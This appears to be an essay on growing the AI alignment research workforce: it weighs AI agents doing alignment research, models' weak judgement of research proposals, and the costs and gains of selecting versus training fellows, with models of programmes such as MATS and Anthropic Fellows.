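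For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while methods from experienced human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started with a score of 60%, for example, the agents would have raised it to 94% and the humans to 68%. The agents reached their figure through repeated testing, which suggests that when tests are easy to run, a researcher can partly make up for poor judgement about which method to try by trying many. The comparison doesn't show that the agents' first ideas were better than the humans'.

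But the agents began with a list of failures and a way to score each fix. They did not have to decide whether these failures mattered most, or whether a high score would mean that a much more capable model was safe. Similarly, agents in an earlier Anthropic study outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, but the company had chosen that problem for them.

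*Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical alignment research, which is much like ordinary science, from kinds of research that are harder to evaluate. AI agents should help most with empirical research, because they can check whether a change worked. If agents keep improving, the scarce skills will be deciding what to measure and judging work that can't be evaluated with a score.

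These studies also bear on the argument between Wentworth and Hubinger. Training AI to help align AI, the idea Wentworth heard most often from newcomers, is now a working research programme at a leading AI company, which supports Hubinger's view that it was a reasonable direction. It doesn't answer Wentworth's deeper worry that success on problems we can measure today may not help with the ones that matter later. But a mentor who had persuaded every newcomer to drop the idea in 2022 would have steered them away from what became a productive area.

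Models seem to be much worse than researchers at judging research ideas. Baig and colleagues gave models 92 pairs of proposals from the *TASTE* study, choosing pairs in which a confident researcher had clearly preferred one. Other researchers agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, only just better than guessing. None of the other models clearly beat chance.

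Some mistakes looked easy to correct. The models often favoured the proposal that best answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. Since the test rewards agreement with a small group of researchers, a model with better judgement than theirs could get a low score.

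Better AI agents could make good judgement harder for people to learn. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers use AI tools much more effectively than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code because they can't see what is wrong with it. The employers also expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Nanda advises beginners to start with this kind of work because they can learn quickly from its results. If agents take it over, fewer people may get the experience that leads to good judgement.

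Agents could also speed up the slowest part of learning taste. If an agent could do in two weeks what now takes a researcher six months, a student could see the results of about 78 projects in three years, instead of six projects. In the earlier example, with 39 projects of each kind, her chance of identifying the better kind would rise from 54% to about 95%. This would help only with projects that produce a clear result within two weeks. To judge a theory about AI systems that don't yet exist, she would still have to rely on argument or a mentor's opinion.

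## Should money go to finding rare people or to training more of them?

If AI agents take over routine experiments, research taste will matter more, and funders may want to look for the few people who already have it. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how much researchers differ in ability, how well a test can identify the best of them, and how much a programme improves the people it admits.

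### What a selection test is worth

Suppose that the logarithm of applicants' future output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, so that a larger σ means a heavier tail. A selection score has a correlation of ρ with log output. A programme admits the share p of applicants who score above a cut-off c, measured in standard deviations above the average score. Then

average output of those admitted / average output of all applicants = Φ(ρσ − c) / p

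where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(ρσ − c) is the share of the whole pool's output that comes from the people admitted. Dividing it by their share of the pool gives the selection gain.

MATS had about 120 places for 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, so p is 5.5% and c is 1.6. If σ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the people admitted would account for Φ(0.5 − 1.6), or 13.6%, of the pool's output, about 2.5 times their share of the applicants.

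| σ | Share of output from the top 10% | Selection gain if ρ = 0.28 | Selection gain if ρ = 0.5 | ρ needed for a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| 1.28 | 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 76% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.19 |

Nobody has measured σ for alignment researchers, so its values here are illustrative, though the middle row matches the finding that about 10% of scientists produce half of all publications. The values of ρ are also illustrative. They come from comparing MATS applications with mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. The 0.28 is the figure for cohort 7.0 before an adjustment that reduces it to about zero, and the 0.5 is the adjusted figure for cohort 8.0. Applications might be better at ranking the whole applicant pool, or worse at predicting a lifetime's output.

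In this model σ and ρ affect the gain only through their product, so doubling the spread between researchers (σ) raises the gain as much as doubling the correlation (ρ). If ρ is zero, the gain is 1 however heavy the tail is. Believing that a few people produce most of the value therefore justifies paying for selection only if a test can find them.

The formula also assumes that the test works as well at the top of the range as lower down, but MATS's composite score seems to work mainly by ruling people out. Suppose a test identified the best 40% of applicants perfectly but couldn't rank them. People admitted at random from that group would average 1.9 times the pool's average output if σ were 1, and 2.4 times if σ were 2. This multiple could never exceed 2.5, because 40% of the people can't produce more than all of the output. A funder hoping to find one exceptional researcher in a thousand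 needs a test that separates the exceptional from the very good, and the MATS results give little evidence that such a test exists.

### When training multiplies ability

If σ is 1, training that doubled everyone's output would raise a cohort's total output as much as selecting fellows with a test that has a ρ of 0.37. But some of the fellows would have done research anyway, so not all of that output is due to the funding.

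Take the average applicant's output without training as 1, and write G for the selection gain. Suppose training multiplies a fellow's output by m, and that without the programme she would still have done a fraction k of her untrained work in the field. Then

added output per fellow = G × (m − k)

Someone who would otherwise have left alignment research has a k of 0, so all her output counts, while someone who would have found the same job anyway has a k of 1, so only her improvement counts. The table shows what a programme adds per fellow if σ is 1. The programme's current test has a ρ of 0.28, and its training raises output by 10%. It could improve the test to reach a ρ of 0.5, or improve the training to raise output by 20%.

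| Without the programme, fellows would have | At present | With the better test | With the better teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| done research anyway | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| left the field | 1.88 | 2.73 | 2.05 |

The better test raises the benefit by 45% in both rows, while the better teaching raises it by 100% in the first row and 9% in the second. Improving the teaching is therefore most worthwhile for people already committed to the field. Selection matters more for people the field would otherwise lose, because the programme gains all of their ability, not just a small improvement to it. Half of the fellows in the summer 2023 survey would otherwise have spent the summer on independent research, so many of them were probably closer to the committed group in the first row.

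Selection and training are complements here. If fellows would have done research anyway, better selection is valuable only when training has an effect, and it becomes more valuable as training improves.

The best applicants may also have the highest k, the share of their work they would do in the field without the programme. Suppose a strong applicant has 2.5 times the average output and would do 90% of her work in the field anyway, while an average applicant would do only 10%. If training raises both people's output by 20%, the programme adds 2.5 × (1.2 − 0.9) = 0.75 by admitting the strong applicant and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 by admitting the average one. A programme that admits the best applicants could therefore do less good than one that admits slightly weaker applicants with no other route into the field.

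### If training helps some people more than others

The case for selection depends heavily on the convenient assumption that training multiplies everyone's output by the same factor. If training instead added the same amount to every fellow's output, it wouldn't matter who attended, and a programme could save the cost of screening.

If training helps only the weaker half of the 2,200 applicants, a test with a ρ of 0.5 would admit about 15 people from that half among its 120 fellows. A lottery would admit 60 and produce four times the benefit. If training helps only the top 1%, or 22 people, the same test would admit about 8 of them, a test with a ρ of 0.28 would admit 4, and a lottery would admit one.

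The evidence leans towards stronger students gaining more from teaching, as they did in Agarwal and Gaule's combinatorics trial. Introductions may help most when people have few contacts, since MATS fellows who already knew people in the field seemed to gain less from new connections. A programme that mainly teaches should then select for ability, while one that mainly makes introductions should look for able people who don't yet know people in the field.

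A single selection score also hides differences in the skills mentors look for. In summer 2026, MATS found that interpretability mentors heavily weighted mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Matching people to the right mentor could therefore improve results without finding anyone more talented.

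### What a place costs

While raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that price, 120 fellows would cost about $4.9 million.

The figure is probably too low for the next cohort. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Over 12 weeks, that is about $18,000 for the stipend and up to $44,000 for computing. If the other costs have stayed the same, a technical fellow who uses the whole budget will cost roughly $75,000.

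If σ is 1, a better test that raised ρ from 0.28 to 0.5 would let 120 fellows produce as much as 184 fellows chosen with the weaker test. Adding 64 places instead would cost $2.6 million at Kidd's figure, or about $1,200 per applicant. Paying all 2,200 applicants $50 an hour for a 12-hour research task like Nanda's would cost MATS about $1.3 million, half as much as the extra places.

But nobody has shown that such a task would raise ρ that far. Nanda calls his own assessment of applicants "still super noisy", even though he reads real research from each of them. Marking 2,200 pieces of research at half an hour each would also take 1,100 hours, many of them from people who could otherwise be mentoring.

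Screening also takes applicants' time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, a log of several fellowship applications, yeedrag (2025) recorded 17.5 hours for Astra, a fellowship run by the research centre Constellation: 3 hours for the initial application, 2 for a coding test, 7 for a work test, 5 for a research assessment and half an hour for an interview. That application ended in an offer, but most don't. If 2,200 people each spent 3 hours on the first stage and 800 of them spent another 14.5 hours on the rest, the total would be about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work.

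Some of this time isn't wasted. Nanda designed his task to be useful practice for people he rejects, and says some of them enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research.

A funder comparing programmes needs a measure that counts the quality of researchers as well as their number. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses models built for the non-profit Center for AI Safety to compare a university group, an undergraduate course, research stipends and the Atlas Fellowship, which taught rationality to students, in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". The unit is useful, but any estimate in it depends on guesses about m and k, which no alignment programme has measured.

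### More places or more applicants

A funder could also keep the test as it is and pay for more places, or for outreach that brings in more applicants. The table shows how much each option would raise the cohort's total output if teaching stays as good in a larger programme and the new applicants are as strong as the old ones.

| | Twice as many places | Twice as many applicants |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, ρ = 0.28 | +83% | +8% |
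| σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 | +72% | +15% |
| σ = 2, ρ = 0.5 | +49% | +30% |

If the selection test is weak, the second 120 fellows are worth almost as much as the first 120, because the programme couldn't tell the two groups apart very well. If the test is good and a few people are worth far more than the rest, the second 120 are worth half as much as the first. The case for admitting more people is therefore stronger when the programme is worse at spotting talent.

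Doubling the number of applicants produces a smaller gain, but it costs much less. An 8% rise is worth as much as 11 extra places, or about $450,000 at Kidd's figure, and outreach may well cost less than that. The MATS selection analysis concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. If so, MATS needs better applicants more than it needs extra applicants of the same kind.

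Outreach is most valuable when it reaches strong people who would otherwise do something else, since their k is low. Mathematical Olympiad contestants from poorer countries could be one such group. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. But its composite score favours people already doing similar work, which undermines this aim.

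### When mentors are the limit

More training places are useful only if somebody can supervise the extra fellows. MATS Research concluded from its interviews that a shortage of senior people was a major bottleneck for technical safety organisations. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality falls, so even employers with money to spare hire only people who need little supervision.

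Fellowships may be less constrained than employers. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor a cohort that had 57 mentors and 98 fellows in the end. A year later, MATS listed 100 mentors for about 120 places. More people are therefore willing to mentor than MATS used in summer 2025. The additional mentors may be less experienced, though, and mentoring for an hour or two a week for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee.

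Nanda argues that a mentor can help several people at once because research taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use. A supervisor can use their own taste to guide others while those people develop theirs. He spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of fellows, or six hours a week for a group of eight. All of his recent fellows published a paper at a leading machine learning conference.

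A fellow can write a good paper by relying on Nanda's judgement without learning to choose the next project alone. Some employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision.

If mentors' time is the main limit, a funder should look at added output per hour of mentoring instead of per dollar. Selection then becomes more valuable, because the funder can't make up for a weak test by paying for 64 extra places. But training also creates future mentors. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, which would mean about 360 fellows at the current cohort size. If one in 20 eventually became a mentor, each year's fellows would add 18 mentors to a group of about 100. A programme would lose this benefit if it selected only for quick results and chose people who didn't want to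 supervise anyone.

### A fellowship as a long trial

Training can itself be a selection test. In *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, David Autor (2001) studied this in a very different labour market, that of American temporary-help agencies, which supply workers to client companies. In a 1994 government survey of 1,002 of the agencies' local offices, 65% offered free training in computer skills such as word processing. Workers usually weren't paid for their training time and didn't have to take a job afterwards. The free training was a puzzle because standard economic theory predicts that employers won't pay to teach skills that workers can take elsewhere.

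Autor argues that free training attracts able workers and reveals who they are. In his model, a worker's output is her ability multiplied by one plus the amount of training. People who think they are able expect to gain the most from training, so they accept lower pay for a while to get it. The agency then watches them learn, which other employers can't do.

Suppose that 80 of an agency's 100 trainees are able and the other 20 turn out to produce nothing. A quarter of the able people leave for personal reasons, and the other 20 trainees all leave because the agency offers them no pay. Half of the 40 people who leave are able, but outside employers can't tell which half, so they will pay each of them only half of what an able worker produces. The agency can keep its 60 remaining able workers for the same wage, and the profit pays for the training.

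The data fit the model fairly well. Pay was about 2% lower at establishments that offered training. In a separate survey, client companies each month hired about 17% of the workers at agencies that offered training, compared with 10.5% at agencies that didn't. But the agencies that offered training were also more likely to require a diploma or previous experience, and the training taught useful skills, so we can't tell from the hiring figures how much of the difference came from what agencies learned about people while training them.

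In every case that Autor observed, training began and ended with a test. He argues that testing without training would usually be less informative, because it wouldn't show how motivated people were or how well they learned. Motivation and speed of learning are also hard to judge from a fellowship application.

The Anthropic Fellows programme, which pays people to do safety research with the company's staff for four months, may work partly as a trial of this kind. Anthropic reports that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that fellows also get $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, the stipend and computing come to about $127,000 per fellow, or roughly $360,000 for each fellow hired if earlier cohorts cost the same. That would be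 a lot to spend on assessing a job candidate, but the company also gets research, and over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme.

Fellows' work is more visible to outsiders than a typist's, so Anthropic can't keep everything it learns about them private. In Autor's model, temp agencies provide less training than would be best for society, and they would provide none if outsiders could see workers' ability. A donor-funded programme doesn't need to profit from private knowledge, so it can share what it learns. Employers told MATS Research that they wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, and one complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

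A trial also costs money that could have paid for more full places. Nanda's trial takes about 32 people and advances about eight. Under older terms in MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people who stopped after his training phase received $4,800, and the full programme paid $14,400. The 24 who didn't advance would have cost $115,200, enough to pay the stipends of eight more fellows.

Suppose trial performance has a correlation of 0.5 with later output. If σ is 1, the best eight of the 32 would together produce the output of 14 average members of the group, slightly less than 16 fellows picked without a trial would produce. If σ is 2, the eight would produce the output of 20. The trial would therefore be worth its cost with the heavier tail even if Nanda could supervise twice as many people, but with the thinner tail it is worthwhile mainly because he can't supervise that many.

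This calculation leaves out what people learn during the trial. Nanda reports that the median participant rated the trial 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In cohort 8.0, five people who didn't advance found other MATS mentors through the trial, and Nanda helped eight to ten others turn their projects into papers. Five of the eight who did advance had little interpretability experience, so the trial may have identified people whom selection by résumé would have missed.

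### Which to pay for first

Some of the employers that MATS Research interviewed would put screening first, and suggested four-week work trials that would produce less research but assess four to five times as many people. The formula gives this idea some support. Suppose that employers want to hire 30 people, and that a 12-week fellowship can assess 120 people with a ρ of 0.6. A four-week trial that assessed 540 people would do as well even if its ρ were only 0.34, assuming that σ is 1 and the extra 420 people are as promising as the first 120.

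The additional applicants probably wouldn't be as strong, since the fellowship would already have taken those who looked best. Shorter trials would also make independence even harder to judge, and other employers in the same interviews said this was already difficult after three months. People rejected after the trial would get four weeks of assessment instead of 12 weeks of mentorship.

A funder who agrees with Wentworth about recruiting people with a physics postdoc's knowledge would instead fund outreach to physics departments. This partly avoids the problem of weak tests, since the departments have already spent years assessing these people, but it relies on physics ability predicting success in alignment.

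Kidd would put more weight on training because he thinks it speeds up even people who would have entered the field anyway. The best argument for his position is that nobody can reliably identify the rare people in advance. If ρ is low, admitting more people lowers average quality only slightly, and some of them will turn out to be exceptional. But ρ may look low only because the existing measures are poor, and better ones might be cheap to develop.

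Perez's estimate that most people could learn to execute well with 6 to 18 months of practice also supports training first, but the main MATS programme is much shorter than that. MATS now pays $7,680 a month during the extension, so another year costs about $92,000 per fellow in stipends alone. The $4.9 million that pays for 120 short places would cover both the short programme and the extra year for at most 37 people, so a funder who wanted to train people for that long would have to choose among applicants even more carefully.
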